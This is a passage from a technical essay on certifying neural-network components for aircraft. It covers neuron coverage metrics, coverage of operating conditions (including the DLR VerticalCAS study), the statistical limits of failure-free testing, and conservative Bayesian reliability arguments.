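Here T is the set of tests, f(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is a threshold that the tester chooses.

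A toy network with two hidden neurons shows how this works. It receives the brightness of a sign's panel, a, and of the background, b, both between 0 and 1. It should report a lit sign whenever a is above 0.5, whatever the background. It calculates:

- u₁ = a − b and u₂ = a + b − 1
- h₁ = max(0, u₁) and h₂ = max(0, u₂), the outputs of the two hidden neurons
- z = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5, and it reports "lit" if z is positive

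| Input | a | b | u₁ | u₂ | z | Network's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Lit | Lit |
| Test 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | Dark | Dark |
| Test 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Dark | Dark |
| Untested input | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Dark | Lit |

With a threshold of zero, test 1 activates both hidden neurons, so neuron coverage is 100% after one test. The network still gets the input in the last row wrong.

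DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, looks more closely at each neuron's output. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give the formulas. For k-multisection coverage, the tester takes the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data, divides it into k equal sections, and calculates

KMNC = (sections that the tests reach) / (k × number of neurons)

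If both neurons ranged from 0 to 0.8 in training and k is 4, test 1 reaches two of the eight sections, or 25%. All three tests together reach five, or 62.5%.

Two related measures count outputs outside the training range. Strong neuron activation coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their training maximum. Neuron boundary coverage also counts outputs below the training minimum, and divides by twice the number of neurons. The three tests score zero on both. An input with a = 1 and b = 0.1 makes h₁ equal to 0.9, which raises strong activation coverage to 50% and boundary coverage to 25%. Boundary coverage cannot exceed 50% in this network, because a ReLU output cannot fall below zero. Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. With k = 1, tests 1 and 2 together reach 100%.

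Sun, Huang and co-authors proposed analogues of MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. In sign-sign coverage, a pair of tests covers one condition neuron and one decision neuron if both change sign between the tests while every other neuron in the condition's layer keeps its sign. In the toy network, tests 1 and 2 do this for the first hidden neuron: u₁ and z change sign while u₂ stays positive. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for the second hidden neuron. Three tests therefore give 100% sign-sign coverage of two conditions, which matches the n + 1 tests for n conditions in MC/DC. Sun, Huang and co-authors also prove that full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage.

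A tester who chose new inputs to increase coverage would still have no reason to pick the untested input that fails. It has the same activation pattern as test 2, with the first neuron off and the second on, and adding it to the tests would not raise any of the percentages above. Even k-multisection coverage would stay at 62.5%, because test 2 already covers the input's section for the first neuron and test 1 covers its section for the second. In the overrun program, a condition is either true or false, and four tests can show what each condition does. A neuron's output has a size as well as a sign, and the network's mistake here depends on the size.

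Surprise adequacy measures how far a test's activations lie from those of the training data, rather than how much of the network's structure the test covers. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the nearest training example that received the same answer as the test, and divides the distance to it by the distance from that example to the nearest one with a different answer. Suppose the nearest "dark" example has activations (0, 0.1), and the "lit" example nearest to that one has (0.5, 0.3). The failing input has activations (0, 0.3), so its surprise is 0.2 / 0.54, or about 0.37, and it looks like an ordinary dark sign. Surprise coverage divides the range of surprise values into bands and counts how many bands the tests reach.

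### Do tests with higher coverage find more faults?

Early results were encouraging. *DeepXplore* searched for inputs that activated previously inactive neurons and also produced different outputs from networks built for the same task. It found thousands of wrong answers. *DeepXplore* also found neuron coverage far more informative than code coverage, because neuron coverage varies with the network and the inputs. Together, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. But the comparison with code coverage is weak evidence for neuron coverage, because a single image can achieve full code coverage.

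Neuron coverage can be almost as easy to complete. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, and reports that faulty behaviour remained even at full coverage. The difference between 25 inputs and 10,000 may be due to the networks or the threshold. In the toy network, changing only the threshold t from 0 to 0.4 cuts test 1's coverage from 100% to 50%.

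*DeepXplore*'s search also pursued two goals at once, so its success does not show which goal led it to the faults. Li and colleagues raised this objection in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In a preliminary exploration, they found adversarial examples (inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail) throughout the small compartments into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour, while natural images were sparse. They concluded that earlier studies had probably found faults by searching for adversarial examples, and that high coverage had contributed little.

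Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, tested how raising neuron coverage affects the quality of tests. They took two established methods for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. In most of their set-ups, higher coverage led to fewer defects found, less natural images, and wrong answers that clustered in fewer classes. They called for test generation that aims to improve those three qualities instead of coverage. Their design gives stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the coverage themselves, although the added term may also have hindered the search for faults in other ways.

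Correlation studies point the same way:

- *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined sign-sign coverage on 200 sets of 1,000 images each, for one image classifier. The rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images in a set was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of the images meant to fool the network.
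- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with the number of faults found in 210 configurations: six pairings of model and data set, seven criteria and five sizes of test set. The criteria included neuron coverage, four from DeepGauge and two forms of surprise coverage. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

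Coverage could also be used to choose images for retraining. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared a coverage-driven image generator with a gradient-based one, which calculates the pixel changes that increase the network's error fastest. The gradient-based method found more defects and improved robustness more. Yang and colleagues repeated the work on four data sets and nine models and confirmed the result. They also retrained networks separately on the generated images that raised coverage and on those that did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting networks.

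Yang and colleagues did find one advantage of the coverage-driven method. It uncovered failures that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair, even when they restricted both methods to the same kind of image change. The two methods evidently find different failures, so a test team could reasonably use both to look for bugs. This result does not show that high coverage makes a test set adequate.

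Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and adversarial examples, not from the glare and fog that affect a runway camera, so it does not prove that neuron coverage would fail on an airborne network. But the case for using neuron coverage in certification has another weakness. When MC/DC reveals an untested condition, an engineer can read the line of code and decide whether it belongs there. An inactive neuron cannot be read this way. The engineer can search for an input that activates it, or remove it and measure the effect, but neither method shows whether the network has learned an unintended function.

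### What came after neuron coverage

Later criteria try to measure something more meaningful than the number of active neurons. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the neurons that matter most to the network's outputs. To address the lack of a link between coverage and defects, *NPC* (Xie, 2022) reconstructs the paths along which a network reaches its decisions and measures how many of them the tests follow. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists further criteria based on combinations of neurons, clusters of outputs and differences from the training distribution.

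One of the better-performing successors is Neural Coverage (NLC), introduced by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, which uses the variance of each neuron's outputs across the tests and the correlations between neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC breaks two basic rules of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter. Variance can fall when a test is added. If a neuron outputs 0 and 1 on two tests, the variance is 0.25, and a third test with an output of 0.5 lowers it to 0.17, although the neuron has been exercised more. Kim and colleagues also question how the quality of the test sets was judged in the original experiments.

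Research has meanwhile moved to larger networks, where the MC/DC analogues require a lot of computation. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) states that the computation needed for sign-sign coverage is proportional to the number of pairs of tests times the square of the number of neurons. This is about 10¹⁴ operations for 1,000 tests and 10,000 neurons, and the study leaves the criterion out of its experiments. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that tests of a network's structure can indicate systematic errors but don't account for the statistical nature of the network's answers.

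### Covering the operating conditions

Engineers can also treat the network as a black box and check whether the tests cover the conditions in which it will operate. Durand and colleagues prefer this approach because developers change and customise network designs too quickly for anyone to certify each one by examining its internal structure. Their approach requires test data that span the range of every parameter in the operational design domain (ODD).

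EASA's *Concept Paper* takes a similar line. The code that runs the network stays under the normal software rules, so the usual coverage objectives still apply to it. For the trained model, EASA expects the team to confirm that:

- its tests cover every requirement placed on the machine-learning constituent
- it has measured performance across all pairs of ODD parameters
- it has checked the model's stability over the whole ODD
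- the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness

The team repeats the check on pairs for the finished constituent. EASA says these activities support confidence that there is no unintended behaviour, which is also the purpose of structural coverage in DO-178C. None of the means EASA lists for this step involves counting neurons.

A small example shows what pairs achieve. Suppose a sign reader has to work in clear air or fog, by day or night, and near to or far from the sign. There are eight combinations, but four kinds of test image cover every pair of conditions:

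| Test image | Weather | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Day | Near |
| 2 | Clear | Night | Far |
| 3 | Fog | Day | Far |
| 4 | Fog | Night | Near |

The images cover every pairing of weather (fog or clear), time (day or night) and distance (near or far). But no image shows a distant sign in fog at night, so these tests will miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions coincide.

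For the runway sign classifier, pairwise coverage is much easier to achieve than full coverage. The classifier's six parameters have 1,296 combinations but only 166 pairs of values, which a few dozen images could in principle cover. A data set with no images for more than half of the combinations could still cover every pair. Engineers who use pairwise testing on ordinary software expect most faults to depend on one or two conditions, but experiments are needed to find out whether this is also true of neural networks.

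Covering every combination of parameter values soon becomes impossible as parameters are added. Twenty parameters with ten bands each give 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer running a million tests per second would need about three million years to test them all. The same parameters have only 19,000 pairs of values to cover. For images, even the list of parameters is incomplete because, as EASA notes, nobody can codify all the backgrounds a camera might see.

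### A collision avoidance system with 55 million cells

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, attempted full coverage for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is close. The system has only five inputs, which they divided into bands: 100 for the altitude difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest, and 9 for the previous advice. This gives 55,296,000 cells (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*).

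They then reduced the number of cells in two steps. First, they collapsed the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to one band each, which left 192,000 cells. Next, they removed encounters they considered unable to end in a near collision. In their scenarios, the other aircraft flies level and the aircraft with the system climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With 10 seconds left, it can close about 533 feet, so any encounter that starts more than 633 feet apart vertically will stay outside the 100-foot limit for a near collision. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

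Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 cells of the reduced set (2.6%). The low figures are unsurprising because the simulations were not designed for coverage, but they show that a data set's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

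Stefani and colleagues' claim that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination is open to doubt. Most of the reduction comes from fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed, and real aircraft climb and descend. The argument from maximum climb rate is sound within its assumptions, because even wrong advice could not bring the aircraft together in time. The argument about aircraft moving apart is weaker, because an aircraft that is below the other and descending is safe only if the network does not tell it to climb, and telling it to climb is the kind of mistake the tests are meant to find.

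### Filled cells and realistic proportions

Complete data can still be unrepresentative. Suppose an aircraft will meet clear air on 90% of approaches and fog on 10%, but half the test images show fog. Both conditions are covered, yet the proportions are wrong. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree:

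D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P is the intended distribution and Q is the distribution of the data. In the example, D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Stefani and colleagues propose a scale on which values from 0.3 to 0.5 are poor and values above 0.5 fail. They chose these limits themselves because EASA sets none.

EASA suggests the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution, but the test becomes too strict with large data sets. For example, if half the data should fall on each side of a line, the test rejects a data set of 1.97 million rows with 50.1% on one side. Stefani and colleagues therefore also use Cramér's V, which divides out the number of rows.

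When the researchers applied both measures to collision avoidance data, the altitude differences covered 89.65% of their bands, but their divergence from the intended distribution was 1.04, a clear fail. Most were within 500 feet, while the intended distribution spread much more widely. Cramér's V for the same data was 0.17, which counts as good, so the verdict depends on the measure. It also depends on the intended distribution, which they chose by expert judgement because they had no suitable data from service. Data that cluster at small altitude differences may be sensible for testing a system meant to prevent collisions.

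Completeness and representativeness can also conflict, especially in small datasets. If a team with a few hundred images adds enough snow, fog and darkness to fill every combination, its dataset will have a far higher proportion of bad weather than the aircraft will meet. Adding one row to each empty band barely changes the proportions when there are already two million rows. Durand and colleagues suggest including the rare cases and weighting them by how likely they are in operation.

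The applicant still has to justify how finely to divide the ODD and how many tests each cell needs. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single data point, but stress that this shows only that someone has tried the system there. If the network gives the right answer in one randomly chosen test in a cell, its failure rate there could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

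## Can testing demonstrate a very low failure rate?

Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 hours takes far more than one test without a failure in each cell of the operating conditions, and a short calculation gives how much testing is needed.

### Failure-free hours

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour and its failures are independent of each other. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to about 0.05 when λT reaches 3. A component with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore get through T hours cleanly less than 5% of the time. An engineer who has seen T clean hours can claim, with 95% confidence, that

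λ ≤ 3/T

For a function that works once per landing, landings take the place of hours.

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B, so the major class is the one that matters for now. Ten test aircraft flying 500 hours a year would need 60 years to collect 300,000 hours. An airline fleet could collect them in a year by running the component in shadow mode, on real flights but with its output unused. EASA's cap at level C therefore keeps the required failure rate within the range that direct testing can support.

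However, the learned component gets only part of that limit. In the fault tree for the overrun warning, the hardware accounted for 7 × 10⁻⁶ of the permitted 10⁻⁵ per landing. A learned component in the same system would have to stay within the remaining 3 × 10⁻⁶, and demonstrating that by testing would take a million landings without a failure.

The component's true failure rate also has to be much lower than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the component has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a failure, compared with 74% if the rate is 10⁻⁶.

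A failure during the test doesn't necessarily invalidate the claim, if the test plan allowed for it and the team leaves the component unchanged. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one failure and 7.8 with three, so demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 474,000 or 775,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure astronomical, which is true at 10⁻⁹, even without a failure, but not at 10⁻⁵.

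Nuclear engineers have shown that testing can support modest reliability claims. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in Britain. The designers first required it to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware system. The regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and later statistical tests supported the figure with high confidence. Supporting it at 99% confidence takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

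### Why nobody can test to 10⁻⁹

Two papers published in 1993 shaped the debate about much lower failure rates. The first, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour mission is 10⁻⁹. Engineers testing one copy should expect to wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, or about 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once.

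Butler and Finelli then examine ways engineers might avoid the wait. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the failures found during debugging to predict how reliable the program will be after the last repair. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program dropped from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

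Another way is to test faster than real time, which works for systems that receive few inputs. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing takes 1.3 years. They reject this approach for flight control, where ten or more inputs arrive every second, and point out that someone also has to establish whether each answer was right. The input rate is less of an obstacle for functions that work once per landing. If a simulated landing takes ten seconds, one computer can run 300,000 of them in 35 days, and a thousand computers can run three billion in a year. Computing power is then no longer the limit, and the claim depends on how well the simulated landings match real ones.

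The last method they consider is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, in the hope that the versions fail independently. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the system will fail at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably not reveal it, and the calculated rate will be more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

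Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They also examine reliability growth models, failure-free testing and redundancy, but add good engineering practice, the argument aviation relies on most. Good practice probably makes software better, but nobody has the data to show that a given set of practices leads to a given failure rate. Combining the different kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

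Their best-known result concerns an engineer who has no information except the test. Such an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After T clean hours, the probability that the system will survive another t hours is then

T / (T + t)

The chance of surviving as long again is therefore 50%, and the chance of surviving ten times as long is 9%.

Both papers show that testing cannot establish this level of reliability in advance, but neither shows that software cannot reach it. Airliners have flown for decades on software that nobody tested to 10⁻⁹, and their record suggests that much of it is very good. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either lower the requirement or give up measuring it by experiment. For conventional software, aviation gave up measuring it and relied on DO-178C instead. For learned components, a cap at level C amounts to lowering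 the requirement, because 10⁻⁵ lies within the range that Butler and Finelli call moderate, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷.

### The operational profile

A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. It has a failure rate only because the images vary, so the rate depends on which images it receives. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the images it receives in service.

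Suppose a network that finds the runway fails on one approach in a million in clear air and one in 10,000 in fog. If 1% of approaches are foggy, its overall rate is

0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶

An airline could easily fly 300,000 approaches with this component and see no failures. Another airline buys the same component, with the same weights, for a coast where 20% of approaches are foggy. The component's failure rate there is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, double the limit for a major failure condition. The first airline's test results were correct, but only for its own weather.

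The formula 3/T therefore applies only if each situation is as likely to come up in testing as in service. Bishop and colleagues list this as an assumption behind their 4,602 demands, along with a perfect oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer was right. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using a system at random does not sample its operational profile. A data set built to cover the operational design domain (ODD) does not sample that profile either. A team using such a data set has to weight the failure rate in each condition, as in the calculation above, so it needs to know the weights and run enough tests in every condition.

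Those weights are hard to know before the aircraft enters service, as the DLR researchers found with collision avoidance. For camera images, the profile would have to cover every possible scene, not just a few parameters such as fog. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) describe testing based on the operational profile as established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning. They found only two earlier studies that used it for learned components.

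Testing can miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. If dust storms affect one approach in a million and the network always fails in them, they add 10⁻⁶ to the failure rate per approach. A test of 300,000 approaches has only a 26% chance of including a dust storm.

### Simulated, replayed and outdated hours

The simplest way to collect more hours is to simulate them. Simulated hours without a failure put an upper bound only on the rate of failures whose causes the simulator reproduces, such as low sun. Even three billion of them would not reduce the uncertainty about failures whose causes it leaves out, such as an odd reflection from wet paint. Only real flights can reduce that uncertainty. Simulation is still a good way to find faults, and a failure in a realistic simulation is strong evidence against a component. But a failure-free simulation supports a low failure rate only as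 far as there is evidence that the simulator includes everything that could make the network fail.

Replayed data avoid this problem because the images are real. But if a team plays 1,000 recorded landings through a frozen network 300 times, it still has only 1,000 landings, because the network gives the same answers each time. Replay also leaves out the effect of the network's output on what the camera sees next, since the recorded images are fixed. On a real approach, if the network steers slightly to the left, the next image shows the runway from a little further left, and the error may grow or correct itself.

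Levy and Perl (2026) claim in *Bounding the Black Box* that testing a system on recorded images with small random changes can produce a definitive upper limit on its true failure rate. Their method makes many altered copies of an image and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. It fits a normal distribution to these scores, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates how often the score would exceed a danger threshold. A few hundred copies can therefore yield a very small probability, even if none of them made the network fail.

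That small probability comes from the fitted curve, and a few hundred copies are too few to show whether the curve is right so far from the data. Suppose one alteration in 100,000 triggers a different kind of mistake. A sample of 1,000 copies will miss it 99% of the time, and the curve will still appear to fit well. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their assumption about the distribution does not always hold. Their method also covers only small changes to images the team already has, so it cannot put a limit on failures in scenes that nobody has photographed.

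Even real flights may provide less evidence than their number suggests. If an aircraft makes ten landings on one runway on the same foggy day, the network may get all ten right or all ten wrong. If landings always came in groups of ten that succeeded or failed together, 300,000 landings would provide only as much evidence as 30,000 independent ones. Successive camera frames have the same problem, but more severely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) both address how to assess a system without assuming that its tests are independent.

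Finally, test hours are evidence only for the version of the component that was tested, so strictly the count of failure-free hours returns to zero after retraining. Retraining can alter any of a network's weights, and a network that learns to handle snow may get worse at dusk. When a programmer repairs one line of conventional code, by contrast, an engineer can often show which functions the change affects and keep the evidence for the rest.

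### Adding what engineers already believe

The formula 3/T is based only on the test results. An engineer who has read the code, or proved parts of it correct, knows more and can use that knowledge through Bayesian inference. The engineer first expresses it as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates. The test results then shift the distribution towards the rates that best explain them.

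The difficulty is choosing the prior. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters do. Experts on critical software get almost no such feedback, because they see few products and never learn the true failure rate of the good ones.

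Stating only part of the prior does not solve the problem by itself. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 cannot, on that basis alone, conservatively claim a failure probability of one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues examined the conservative form of this reasoning, which assumes the worst about whatever the expert leaves unstated. Here, that means assuming a 1% chance that the system fails on every demand. Its expected failure probability is then about 1%, ten times the claim. A single successful test would rule out that particular worst case, which is why the approach becomes useful only when the expert adds a record of failure-free operation.

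Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. An assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, updates every prior consistent with those beliefs using the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that as the assessor specifies more of the prior, this result approaches the one from ordinary Bayesian inference.

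In the simplest case, the assessor gives a probability t that the system never fails. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst prior then puts all the remaining probability, 1 − t, on a single failure probability q. After n clean demands, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is

(1 − t) q (1 − q)ⁿ / [t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The bottom of this fraction is always more than t. The term q(1 − q)ⁿ is small if q is close to 1, because the tests would have exposed such a bad system, and also if q is close to 0, because such a system hardly ever fails. It is largest when q is about 1/n, just low enough for the system to have a fair chance of passing the tests, and its value there is about 1/(en), where e is 2.718. The expected probability of failure is therefore at most about

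(1 − t) / (t e n)

For t = 0.9 and n = 100,000, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer with no prior knowledge would get an expected value of 10⁻⁵ from the same tests, so the belief lowers the figure by a factor of about 25.

| Prior probability of never failing | 10,000 clean demands | 100,000 clean demands | 1,000,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
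| 0.9 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

These are expected values, which a fault tree needs, not 95% limits. They are also worst cases only for this one quantity. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using the same worst-case prior to calculate other quantities, such as the probability that the system is now perfect, because a prior that gives a pessimistic value for one quantity can give an optimistic value for another.

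Confidence that a system is perfect is especially valuable over long periods, because a 90% chance of perfection gives at least a 90% chance of never failing, however many aircraft carry the system and however long they fly. Strigini and Povyakalo find that even with a prior probability of perfection of only 0.5, a fleet of cars that has completed one year without failures has a more than 80% chance of completing another, even in the worst case. They also explain that tests are still necessary because few people would accept a 90% chance of perfection if an imperfect system might fail on one flight in a hundred.

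Assessors can base t mainly on earlier products from the same organisation that never failed, or on checks known to catch nearly all faults. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops the first approach, using the operating experience of similar systems. Neither source is firm. For example, a product that has never failed may still contain a fault. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the theory that standards such as DO-178C work by giving confidence in the absence of faults.

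Lowering t from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the expected failure probability nine times higher, and experience gives some reason to lower it. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which thorough assessments before operation turned out to be badly wrong. In his slides for a 2025 workshop, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini says that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that human wickedness is not the reason.

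### A prior for a network that is known to err

A conventional program can be perfect, at least if it is simple. One observed failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero, so an assessor cannot assign a 90% probability of perfection to a network that misses the runway in 3 of 10,000 test images. The formula above therefore does not apply to such a network.

A missed image need not be a system failure. Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would violate the safety requirements, and a landing system can tolerate an error in one frame if the next ones are processed correctly. "Perfect" would then mean that the network never makes errors in enough consecutive frames to cause such a violation. An assessor needs a reason to believe this. For conventional software, the reasons come from reading the code and from the record of similar programs. Nobody can read a network in this way,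 and there appears to be no certified predecessor with a record to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, so they don't rely on the absence of faults in learned components.

A weaker belief may be easier to defend. Strigini and Povyakalo also consider systems that are "quasi-fault-free", with a failure rate that is close to zero but not known to be zero. Suppose an assessor gives a probability t that the component fails on no more than a fraction ε of demands. As long as nε is small, the same reasoning gives an expected failure probability of at most about

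ε + (1 − t) / (t e n)

With t = 0.9, ε = 10⁻⁷ and 100,000 clean demands, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, nearly as low as with a belief in perfection. With ε = 10⁻⁵ it is about 10⁻⁵, and further tests barely improve it because the assessor has claimed nothing better than 10⁻⁵. The long-term guarantee also disappears, since at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per landing, a fleet that makes 100 million landings would have ten failures on average.

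The argument then depends on where the prior belief in ε comes from. It cannot come from testing alone, because 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per landing would take 23 million landings without a failure, and a team with that evidence would not need the prior. It also must not come from the tests later used to update it, because the team would then count those tests twice.

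Dong and colleagues offer their method partly as another source of the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need. They examine small regions around known inputs, in which the right answer should stay the same, and estimate how often the network errs within each region. They then weight these estimates by the operational profile to obtain the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. They tried the method on underwater vehicles in simulation and on a real ground vehicle. It uses more than a count of right and wrong answers, but it starts from inputs the team already has, and a camera image can differ from all of them in far more ways than any set of small regions can cover. A prior of 90% for a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ would therefore still rest mostly on judgement.

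At level C, a team doesn't need a prior. It can fly 300,000 landings without a failure, or a million if the hardware accounts for most of the allowed failure rate, and claim a failure rate of at most 3/T, where T is the number of landings. This takes longer than using a prior, but a critic can check every step.

### Evidence from service

Aircraft in service accumulate landings much faster than any test programme. Suppose a team obtains approval for a runway detector after 300,000 landings in shadow mode without a failure, and 200 aircraft then use it for 1,500 landings a year each. After one year without a failure, the total is 600,000 landings and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate falls from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. After four years without a failure, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the detector fails once in those four years, the limit is 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, still well within the requirement.

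Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more ambitious version called bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need to fly a billion hours without a catastrophic failure, but in its first year the few aircraft in service fly only about 100,000 hours. They estimate that engineers who are already 95% confident that the software has no faults need only 10,000 hours of testing without a failure to be confident about that first year. The first year's experience then supports the claim for the second, and so on.

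Most of the confidence in this example comes from the prior. A 95% chance of having no faults already gives at least a 95% chance of surviving any number of hours. Under the conservative calculation, 10,000 failure-free hours raise the worst-case chance of surviving the next 100,000 to only about 96%. Without the prior, that chance would be 9%. Bootstrapping therefore helps little with a learned component that must never fail. It suits a major failure condition better, because the rules allow such a condition to occur occasionally across a fleet, and engineers only have to show that it stays rare.

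Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, objects that bootstrapping exposes early users to more risk. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts bootstrapping when the developers already have good grounds for confidence. They reply that the early risk is tolerable because the engineers show that it is low enough for the exposure at the time, then lower their estimate of the risk as experience grows.

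This calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/T to 3/(0.5T). For a runway detector, engineers can find errors after the flight by comparing each output with the position recorded by the aircraft's other instruments. An overrun warning is harder to check because, although false alerts are obvious, a missed alert can occur only on a landing that needed one. If one landing in 100,000 needs an alert, only about three in 300,000 landings can reveal a missed alert.

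To update a failure rate, and not only to notice the drift in conditions that concerns EASA, a team would need to record:

- the number of times that the component was used, including the uneventful ones
- the conditions each time, so that the team can compare the actual operational profile with the assumed one
- the component's output and an independent measurement of the right answer
- the version of the network

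Service also reveals faults that engineers can repair. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. Repairing a neural network usually means retraining it, which creates a new version with no service record of its own.

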